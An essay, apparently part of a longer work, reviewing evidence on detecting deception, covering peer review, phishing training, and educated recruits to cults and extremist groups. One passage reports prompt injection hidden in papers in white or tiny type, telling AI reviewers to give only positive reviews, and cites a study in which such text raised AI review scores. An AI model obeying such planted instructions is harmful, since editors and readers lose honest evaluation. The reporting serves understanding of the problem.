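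The reviewers' verdicts were better than these counts suggest. Of the 199 who gave Baxt a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper and only 15 wanted to accept it. A reviewer may also stop listing errors after finding enough to reject a paper, so the counts probably understate how many errors some reviewers could detect.

Having several reviewers helps, though many errors still get through. If each reviewer finds a given error 29 percent of the time, as in the *BMJ* trial, and they work independently, three reviewers will all miss it about 36 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). But reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, the error that the *BMJ* reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Subtler errors would therefore get past three reviewers more than 36 percent of the time.

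The *BMJ* trial also tested training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper in the trial was bad, this could reflect better judgement, a harsher attitude, or both.

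Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers the ten trials of reviewer training that had appeared by 2022 and concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. Seniority doesn't seem to help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the background factors, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, didn't predict higher ratings. Callaham later found that reviewers got worse over the years, according to Science News' *Peer review*. All of these reviewers were already specialists, so the results don't suggest that a layperson would do as well.

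### Hoaxes

Alan Sokal, an American physicist, carried out the best-known hoax on an academic journal in 1996, when he published a parody in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. His article argued, with a lot of nonsense about physics and mathematics, that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. *Social Text* didn't use outside reviewers at the time, so no physicist checked the article before it appeared. The hoax shows that one group of editors published claims they weren't equipped to judge, from an author whose credentials they trusted, but it can't show that peer review fails.

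The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger test for *Science* in 2013. He used a computer program to generate hundreds of versions of one paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, with errors any competent reviewer should have caught. He sent them to 304 open-access journals, which make papers free to read and often charge authors instead. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), 157 journals accepted the paper, 98 rejected it, and the rest were defunct or hadn't decided. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62 percent accepted it.

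In most cases, it seems that no expert read the paper and so none was fooled by it. Bohannon found no sign of peer review behind about 60 percent of the decisions. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. He also took many of the publishers from a list of suspected predatory ones, which publish almost anything for a fee. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal with real reviewers, questioned the paper's ethics and then rejected it as poor science.

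Bohannon had no control group of subscription journals, so his results can't show that open-access journals are worse. He told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals but that they took too long to reply. He also sent no sound papers, so we can't tell whether the journals he tested accept good papers more often than bad ones.

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian, three critics of what they called "grievance studies", wrote 20 hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. When the *Wall Street Journal* exposed them, journals had accepted seven papers and were still considering seven, and the hoaxers had given up on the other six. In one published paper, they claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs at parks in Portland, Oregon, an implausible number that reviewers might have questioned.

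The hoaxers blamed the politics of these fields, but they didn't submit papers to journals in other fields for comparison. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz later reconstructed the project as an experiment. He found that papers did better when they claimed to report data, and that higher-ranked journals were more likely to reject them. He also found that the hoaxers had learned from reviewers' advice how to write an acceptable article, which blurred the line between a hoax and a real paper. Helping an author fix a paper's argument is much of a reviewer's job, but it doesn't verify that the author made the observations the paper reports.

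In 2005, three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles meaningless computer-science papers from random phrases. A conference accepted one without review. Other people then submitted SCIgen papers as real research, apparently to lengthen their lists of publications. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé found 243 papers containing the program's characteristic phrases, and estimated that such papers made up about 75 in every million in computing. The acceptance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many were submitted. But any specialist who read one would have seen that it made no sense, so their publication is evidence of missing review rather than gullible reviewers.

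### The people who noticed

Diederik Stapel was a star of Dutch social psychology and a dean at Tilburg University. He often told students and colleagues that he would run their experiments himself at schools where he had contacts, and later handed them the finished data. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of ways to spot false data, explains that many social psychologists respected him so much that they didn't question this arrangement at first.

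Reviewers at dozens of journals missed or excused implausibly large effects in the social psychologist Diederik Stapel's papers. Three young researchers in his department exposed the fraud. They collected observations for months and took them to the head of the department in August 2011. Stapel confessed, and investigators eventually established fraud in 55 of his papers. The investigators found that others, including two professors, had been suspicious earlier, and wrote that the young whistleblowers had shown more courage and curiosity than the full professors.

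Outsiders exposed Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to hold hospital records from around the world. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study based on the company's records of 96,032 COVID-19 patients. It reported that those given the drug hydroxychloroquine died more often. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days.

James Watson, a statistician at a malaria research unit in Bangkok, organised an open letter listing the study's oddities. Average doses in North America were higher than American regulators recommended, and patients on different continents were suspiciously similar in health and habits. Journalists at *The Guardian* noticed that the study reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by a date when the whole country had recorded 67. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors its full data, and *The Lancet* retracted the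 paper less than two weeks after publishing it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on the company's data within an hour.

Only one of the authors had ever been able to see the patient records. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, points out that it was odd for the others to announce that they could "no longer" vouch for the data. The reviewers relied on the co-authors, who relied on the company, much as Madoff's investors relied on one another.

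In a more recent case, the paper was never published in a journal. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. It reported that those who used an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that the best scientists gained the most. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, and his MIT colleague David Autor both praised it publicly. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, was considering it.

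In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the work with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. The university investigated and announced in May that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. It cited privacy law and published no details, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found.

The paper was about economics, but the economists judging it were experts in study design, and the design was very good, with the company supposedly introducing the tool to teams in random order. Judging whether a company could have so many materials scientists and such neat records of their discoveries required knowledge of materials research, and the person who doubted it came from that field.

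### Paper mills and AI

These frauds were the work of individuals or small companies. Paper mills produce fraudulent papers in bulk and sell them, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications for a degree or a promotion. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 papers from its subsidiary Hindawi's journals after finding that mills had exploited guest-edited special issues. Some of the reviewers were fake or took part in the scheme. Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific papers was doubling about every 15 years.

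Papers from paper mills have often passed peer review in name only, so the thousands of retractions don't measure how easily experts are deceived. But because of these papers, readers can no longer take publication in a journal as a sign that an expert examined the work.

AI systems can now write papers that satisfy reviewers, at least at a modest level. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers, written by its software without human help, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The software had run real experiments, and workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference, so the reviewers' favourable judgement was reasonable.

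Invented references are a clearer failure of review, because reviewers can catch them without seeing any data, by looking them up. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in January 2026 that it had found more than 100 non-existent references in about 50 papers accepted the previous year by NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Those were about 1% of the papers it checked. Few reviewers look up references when they have 20 or more pages to read.

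Some reviewers have also begun using AI to write their reviews. Pangram, another detection company, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 edition of the conference where Sakana ran its test. *BadScientist*, a 2025 study, used one AI system to write papers with fabricated results and others to review them. The AI reviewers often gave scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes in reviews that also noted the results looked suspicious.

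Authors can also hide instructions in a paper for an AI reviewer to follow, a technique called prompt injection. The newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that 17 papers posted online by researchers at 14 institutions contained such instructions in white or tiny type, including to give only a positive review. Rui Ye and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden text raised the average score an AI reviewer gave from about 5.3 to about 8 out of 10. A human reviewer who found the same text would presumably reject the paper.

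### What catches invented data

*How to improve scientific peer review* cites the view of Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman, who study scientific publishing, that reviewers can be expected to catch misused statistics and exaggerated conclusions but find deliberate fabrication very hard to detect. The planted-error experiments suggest that reviewers catch even misused statistics and exaggerated conclusions less reliably than this view assumes, though most reviewers did reject the doctored papers.

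Insiders are the most common source of fraud allegations, according to *Addressing researcher fraud*. They know things no reviewer can see, such as whether anyone has ever visited the schools where the experiments supposedly took place. The article also quotes a review which found that the consequences for whistleblowers' income, research and careers are often disastrous, even when they are right.

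Repeating an experiment should also expose fraud, but it works slowly. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, claimed around 2000 to have made transistors from single layers of molecules. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce his results, but people could attribute the failures to his unusual skill. He was caught in 2002, when Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell noticed that graphs from different experiments had identical random noise. An investigating committee found that he had deleted his original data files and had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined.

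Readers can check a paper's images and numbers without a confession or a second laboratory. Miyakawa recounts that researchers screened the images in 20,621 published papers by eye and found problems in 3.8 percent of the papers, at least half of which showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a check on averages that takes only arithmetic. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people answered a question on a scale of whole numbers and that their average was 3.47. Their answers would have to add up to 86.75, which is impossible because whole numbers add up to a whole number. The nearest possible averages are 3.44 and 3.48. When Brown and Heathers applied this check to 71 psychology papers, about half contained at least one impossible average, though many of these were probably honest mistakes.

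John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, uses a subtler check. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups should differ in traits such as age and weight only as much as chance would produce. In 2012 he showed that the groups in trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii were very unlikely to have come from real randomisation. The investigation that followed led journals to retract 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

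Carlisle then examined 526 trials submitted to his journal between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them, he also obtained the spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. He found false data in 44 percent of the trials with spreadsheets and 2 percent of those without. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because at first he requested spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious, and from 2019 he requested them from researchers in the countries that submitted the most trials. He also relied on his own judgment to decide whether data were false, and he knew where each trial came from.

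Comparing trials from one country removes some of the problem. Before the policy change, Carlisle found false data in none of the 39 trials from mainland China that he judged without a spreadsheet. Afterwards, he found it in nearly half of the 48 Chinese trials that came with one. His expertise hadn't changed, and it seems unlikely that the authors had suddenly become so much less honest.

Even with the spreadsheets, he could miss fabricated data. In one trial he didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. He took another trial through five revisions and published it before he asked for the data. When he sorted that spreadsheet by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole blocks of patients.

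Asking for data has an effect in itself. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that when *Anaesthesia* requested patient data from 68 trials, 87 percent of authors sent them, and 9 percent found errors in their own manuscripts once they knew that someone would look. At *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa asked for raw data only for the 41 manuscripts whose results seemed "too beautiful to be true". Authors withdrew 21 of them, and he rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or didn't match the paper. Some authors may have had real data but not wanted the trouble of gathering them.

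Miyakawa knew his field well enough to suspect a problem, as Watson did with the doses and the computer scientist did with the materials, but he couldn't settle the matter until he asked for the data. He admits that a careful fabricator would invent results too modest to make him suspicious. Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts that he had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. For 12 of these, he and his colleagues asked the authors for the raw data behind a single figure, and nobody sent a complete set.

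## Does security training protect against phishing?

Office workers often decide in seconds whether to trust an email. Criminals exploit this through phishing, which means sending messages that seem to come from a trustworthy source to get the recipient to give up a password, open a harmful file or send money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to a particular person. Phishing is a form of social engineering, the practice of getting into a system by manipulating people instead of attacking the software.

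Many employers test their staff by sending them simulated phishing emails and recording who clicks. Employees who click often see a web page explaining the mistake, a method security companies call embedded training. Sommestad and Karlzén pooled 48 papers in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* and found that people fell for an average of 21 percent of the emails.

Unlike fraud surveys, simulated phishing campaigns don't depend on people's memories. But a click doesn't always lead to harm, since some people look at a suspicious page and leave.

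### Three large trials

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the researchers sent ten different fake emails to more than 19,500 employees, most of whom received eight. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of embedded training. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

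Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically reliable, but the wording of the email mattered far more. The table shows the share of people who clicked on each of five emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
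| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolling for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked on at least one phishing email. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth, so people who hadn't yet clicked were still at risk.

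All employees also had to take a security course every year. Because they took it at different times, Ho and colleagues could check whether people who had taken it recently were less likely to click, and found that they were not. The odds of clicking fell slightly with each month since the course, though they would be expected to rise if people were forgetting useful lessons. The fall could easily be chance. Since everyone was supposed to take the course, this doesn't rule out some lasting benefit from taking it for the first time.

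A larger study found that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a Swiss company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half. Trained employees also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

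A possible reason is that the training page reassured people. Among those who remembered seeing it, 43 percent said it made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to fill in the questionnaire did so, and not all of them had seen the page.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some watched training videos, and others also did interactive exercises. Each employee later received one fake email. Of the trained employees, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of those who hadn't yet been trained.

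The company was legally required to train most of its staff that year, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about two fewer clicks per hundred people to more than three extra. The result is consistent with the small benefit in San Diego, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

### Why some studies report larger benefits

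Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course. The share of fake emails that fooled people dropped from 8.5 percent in January to about 4.2 percent at the end of the year.

However, the study had no untrained group, and the emails changed from month to month. Some of the 31 emails fooled nobody, while one fooled 36 percent of the people who received it, so employees could have appeared to improve because later emails were easier. Attackers may also use emails that are harder to spot than those employers choose for tests.

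Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 percent of the employees who fell for one email never fell for another. This sounds impressive, but most people would do the same without learning anything. Suppose every employee received ten emails and had a 5.1 percent chance of falling for each, which was the average in the study:

chance of falling at least once = 1 − 0.949^10 = 41%

chance of falling exactly once = 10 × 0.051 × 0.949^9 = 32%

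Of the people who fell at least once, 32/41, or about 78 percent, would never fall again.

Raw click rates can also make training look more harmful than it is. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. People who had clicked on one fake email, and so seen the training page, clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Part of this 11-point gap exists because some people are more likely to click on any email, and those people see the training page more often. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

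Volunteers in laboratories also pay more attention to training than employees do. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the training. At UC San Diego Health, employees closed the training page within ten seconds in more than half of the sessions, and finished it in only 24 percent. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking a later phishing link than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

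Lain, Jost and colleagues later tested which part of embedded training works by sending 4,554 employees of a Swiss company three fake emails over six weeks (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). The table covers employees who fell for at least one email.

| What happened after a mistake | Fell for exactly two | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
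| Email warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email, which taught people nothing about how to spot phishing, worked at least as well as the training page. This suggests that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. But the figures for all three emails come from very few people, since 7.9 percent of the untrained group was only ten employees. Six weeks is also too short to show how long a reminder's effect lasts. Promising people a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails made no clear difference.

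Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and also found that training improved knowledge more than behaviour. It raised knowledge and other predictors of behaviour, such as attitudes, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The average effect on behaviour was about a third of a standard deviation, and so uncertain that it might be zero. Someone who can spot a phishing email in a quiz may still click on one when rushing through their inbox.

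### Do technical staff click less?

In the Swiss study of 14,733 employees, people who used computers for general office work were no less likely to fall for fake emails than people who rarely used one. Employees who worked all day with a single specialised program, such as shop assistants, fell for them most often. Office workers reported 22 percent of the fake emails they received, while the other two groups reported 10 percent and 8 percent.

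Office workers include accountants and marketing staff, so this is a weak test of technical expertise. A 2021 study by the security company F-Secure compared IT staff with employees overall. At one organisation, 24 percent of IT staff clicked on a fake email, about the same as the 25 percent for all employees. At another, 21 percent of IT staff clicked, against 11 percent overall. Software developers and network engineers may know little about phishing, and may handle many automated messages containing links. The fake emails may also have resembled the messages that IT staff normally receive.

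These results show that technical work in general doesn't protect people, but they don't measure how susceptible phishing specialists are. I know of no large trial that does.

### Experts who were taken in

Troy Hunt, the security researcher who typed his password into a fake Mailchimp page, had two defences that should have helped. His password manager, a program that fills in saved passwords on the right website, didn't offer to fill in his password. He ignored this because real companies often use different web addresses for signing up and logging in. He also had to enter a one-time code, but the attackers' software passed it to the real Mailchimp before it expired.

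KnowBe4, one of the best-known security training companies, supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health. In 2024 it hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and his photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. When KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, he immediately tried to load malicious software onto it. Monitoring software detected the attempt, and the company's security team cut the machine off within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said he had accessed no data.

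Some attackers spend months or years winning an expert's trust. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers, using a research blog and several Twitter accounts. The hackers befriended real researchers, proposed working together on a software flaw, and sent them files containing malicious code. Researchers interested in software flaws were more useful to the attackers and more likely to accept the invitation.

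Another attacker, using the name Jia Tan, spent more than two years contributing useful improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained the program, was working too slowly and pressed him to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers running the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual.

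Collin had good reason to trust Jia Tan, whose earlier work had mostly been genuine. Checking each message for signs of phishing would not have exposed a collaborator who behaved well for two years. Freund was investigating a measurement that looked wrong, much as Markopolos did with Madoff's returns, so he didn't have to judge Jia Tan's character.

### One mistake is enough

An attacker who writes to a whole company usually needs only one person to make a mistake. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of falling for an email, then:

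chance that at least one falls for it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 employees each have a 2 percent chance of falling for a phishing email, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. If excellent training halved the failure rate to 1 percent, the chance would still be 63 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, the company would need a failure rate of about one in a thousand, far below the rate for even the easiest emails to spot in the San Diego study.

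A company can therefore be easy to break into even if each employee is very hard to fool, so training that would be worthwhile for a person protecting their own savings may do little for an employer.

The calculation overstates the danger in some ways, because a stolen password doesn't always let an attacker do serious damage. The company also needs only one person to report the email. Employees in the Swiss study reported about 9 percent of the fake emails. With 100 recipients, at least one report would be almost certain, and Lain and colleagues estimated that the first would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then delete the email from everyone's inbox, but it would have to be quick. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click for only nine.

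### Phishing written by AI

Spear phishing used to take time because someone had to research each target. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the work. They sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing emails, not tailored to the recipient | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, working alone | 54% |
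| AI, with a person checking its work | 56% |

The experiment had about 25 people in each group, too few to show that AI is exactly as good as an expert, but tailored emails clearly drew more clicks than ordinary ones. At a 54 percent click rate, an attacker who wrote to only three people would have a 90 percent chance that at least one clicked (1 − 0.46^3). Employees at work may be warier than people who volunteered for a study.

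IBM ran a larger test in 2023 on more than 1,600 employees of a health-care company. An email written by IBM's specialists got clicks from 14 percent of recipients, and one written by ChatGPT got 11 percent. But the specialists took about 16 hours, while ChatGPT took five minutes and five prompts. Newer models would probably do better.

So AI may raise exposure even more than susceptibility, because attackers can now cheaply send everyone emails tailored to their jobs, which once only executives received. AI can also write without spelling mistakes, one of the signs that people learn to look for. Rozema and Davis graded their fake emails as harder if they had fewer visible flaws, such as spelling mistakes and odd web addresses, and fitted the recipient's work better. People clicked on 7 percent of the easy emails and 15 percent of the hard ones.

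### Safeguards that don't depend on vigilance

The most effective measure in the Swiss study was a short warning that appeared above suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, and those who saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times, about 64 percent fewer. More detailed warnings did no better than short ones. But the warnings appeared only on the company's own fake emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant phishing. A real filter also puts warnings on genuine emails, so people might begin to ignore the warnings.

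Security keys go further because they still work after a person has been fooled. A key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It creates a separate secret for each website, and the browser identifies the site to the key. On a fake site, the key has no matching secret, so the attacker gets nothing that would work on the real one. A one-time code isn't tied to a website, which is why Hunt could type his into the wrong page. Mailchimp didn't offer security keys at the time.

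In 2022 a group of attackers sent employees of many technology companies text messages that led to fake login pages. According to Rozema and Davis, the attackers compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. One was the communications company Twilio. At Cloudflare, an internet security company, at least 76 employees received the messages and three typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because every employee had a security key. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had confirmed no account takeovers among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017.

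Ho and colleagues conclude that employers would probably get more from security keys and password managers than from training, but warn that both can be awkward to use. Attackers can also get around them, for example by phoning a help desk and persuading the staff to reset an employee's login. Keys wouldn't have stopped the fake researchers, who sent malicious files and didn't need anyone's password. They also wouldn't have stopped KnowBe4's new engineer, because a company gives its employees the keys they need to log in.

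## Why do cults and extremist movements attract scientists and graduates?

Some very destructive groups have included doctors, physicists and engineers, even though joining a cult usually takes months and recruits have time to think, read and ask other people's advice. Intelligence and education should help more with that decision than with a phishing email, which works if its reader makes one mistake in a few seconds.

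### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 12 people and injured nearly 6,000, according to The Japan Times' *an unnerving glance into the abyss* (1999). Of the five men who released the gas, one was a heart surgeon, Ikuo Hayashi, and three had studied physics. Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, had worked out how to make the sarin.

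Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partially blind yoga teacher who had never attended university. His first followers came to his yoga and meditation classes, and many wanted spiritual answers they couldn't find in a career-focused society (*The Aum Shinrikyo Report*). Aum also made religion look like research. Crime Library's *FALSE PROPHET*, a popular true-crime account, describes a device that supposedly recorded the vibrations of Asahara's mantras and sent them through his followers' meditation mats.

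Some recruits had experiences that seemed to confirm the teaching. Kenichi Hirose, one of the three physicists, later wrote that he had read Asahara's books as a graduate student and soon afterwards felt energy rising through his body, as the books had described. A physicist is usually right to take notice when a prediction comes true. But Hirose already knew from the books what to expect, so suggestion could explain the feeling just as well as Asahara's powers could.

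Aum increased its demands in stages. Members went from classes to paid initiations, and the most committed gave away their possessions, left their families and moved into Aum's communes. By then, anyone with doubts had no job, savings or home to go back to. Apologetics Index quotes the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, as saying that people were being killed inside Aum from late 1988. The first death was apparently an accident, which Aum hid. Members then killed a follower who knew about the death and wanted to leave.

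According to Fair Observer, Asahara came to teach that the world was too materialistic to save and deserved punishment, partly in response to families who had hired a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, to help them against Aum. Members murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their baby son in November 1989. Asahara justified such killings by saying that they saved the victims from building up more bad karma. Lifton told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that the plan to bring about the end of the world was mainly Asahara's idea, but that his followers embraced it.

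Hayashi knew what sarin does to people. He testified that he had looked at the passengers on his train and reflected that he was a doctor, but he released the gas anyway. His medical training helped him understand the poison, but it gave him no special knowledge of whether Asahara was enlightened, the claim that had deceived him.

In *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, the religious scholar Keiji Ueshima argues that it was inevitable that many of Aum's followers were science graduates from elite universities, because people who reason well are more likely to see the limits of reason. This might be true of some of them, but most science graduates in Japan also had the chance to notice those limits and didn't join Aum.

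A simpler explanation is that Aum looked for scientists. According to a US Senate staff study reproduced in *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult (2013)*, it had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and actively recruited scientists and technical experts. Asahara then gave the best qualified people important jobs, including making weapons. The members who became famous are therefore a poor guide to who joined, and an even poorer one to who was easy to persuade.

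### The people who said no

To judge how persuasive a cult is, researchers need to know how many people it tried to recruit. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, collected these figures for the Unification Church. Newspapers called its members "Moonies" after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, and many people believed that the church brainwashed its recruits.

Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she became more curious when she met a young member with a good history degree from Cambridge. She couldn't see why he would give up his prospects to sell flowers on the street or agree to marry a stranger. She later followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90 percent didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years.

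According to a 1984 review of her book in The Spectator, about 10 percent of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent of all the volunteers were full-time members two years later. These figures leave out everyone who had turned down the invitation. A summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* says that fewer than one in 200 people who visited one of the church's centres were still members two years later.

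Critics of Barker replied that 4 percent is a remarkable success rate for a short workshop, since the people who joined had given up their ordinary lives. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the church could control almost anyone who attended.

Barker's figures don't show whether graduates were more or less likely than other people to join. The church may have had many educated members because educated people encountered it more often, since its recruiting in the United States focused on colleges.

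Surveys of existing members don't show whether graduates are more likely than other people to join if invited. University of Oregon psychologists surveyed Rajneeshpuram, a commune in Oregon that followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had founded in 1981, and found that most residents had degrees. But many of Rajneesh's Western followers had discovered him by travelling to India in the 1970s, which took money and free time, so graduates may have been more likely to encounter him. The survey does show that a degree didn't prevent people from joining.

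In 1984 a small group of the commune's leaders put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to affect a local election, and 751 people fell ill. Most of the educated residents had no part in the attack, so they did not choose to poison anyone by joining the commune.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

In *Engineers of jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog examined which graduates join extremist groups. They began with a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 196 (69 percent) had been to university. By comparison, only about 12 percent of young people in the Arab world went into higher education in the 1980s.

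The subject of study was known for 178 of the 196. Engineering was by far the most common, with 78 people, followed by Islamic studies with 34. The table compares the share of engineers with two estimates of the expected share.

| Militants | Engineers among them | Engineers in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All 404 | 19% | 3.5% of working men |
| The 178 whose subject is known | 44% | 18% of male students |

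The first row counts everyone whose education is unknown as a non-engineer, so it probably understates the share of engineers. The second row is a fairer comparison because it separates the effect of studying engineering from that of going to university, and it still shows engineers heavily overrepresented.

Engineers also made up 13 of the 22 Islamist extremists in Western countries whose field of study was known. But Gambetta and Hertog found evidence of any university education for only 33 of the 265 people in that sample, so Islamist groups in the West don't seem to have attracted graduates in general.

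Engineers were rarer in other violent movements. They were almost absent from left-wing groups such as the Red Brigades in Italy, whose graduates had mostly studied law or the humanities. Among German and Austrian right-wing extremists, 6 of the 29 known to have attended university were engineers.

Gambetta and Hertog tested two explanations. The first is frustration. Engineering was a prestigious degree in the Middle East, and its graduates expected good jobs that often didn't exist after oil prices fell in the 1980s. If frustration matters, engineers should be less common among militants in countries where they could easily find work. Saudi Arabia was such a country, and only 2 of 20 Saudi militants with a known degree subject were engineers. About nine would have been engineers if the share had matched the 44 percent in the whole sample.

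Their second explanation is that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers. Such people might prefer movements that promise a strict social order, which would explain why engineers joined Islamist and far-right groups but not left-wing ones. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, a higher share than in any other field. First-year students showed the same pattern, so engineers probably have this outlook before they begin their studies.

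The evidence from other countries is weaker. In a survey of 2,816 people in 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates and not reliably more right-wing, though more of them than expected were both religious and right-wing. Gambetta and Hertog didn't test the militants' own personalities. Hertog told Maclean's that he and Gambetta had accepted the personality explanation "very reluctantly" (*Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*). They concluded that frustration and personality worked together.

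Crace (2017), reviewing the book, objects that it puts too much weight on one correlation and barely considers what the militants believed about God and paradise. A reviewer for Middle East Quarterly thinks it spends too much effort arguing that Islamism resembles right-wing extremism. The book's sample also probably over-represents prominent members, because journalists and courts record more about leaders than about ordinary fighters.

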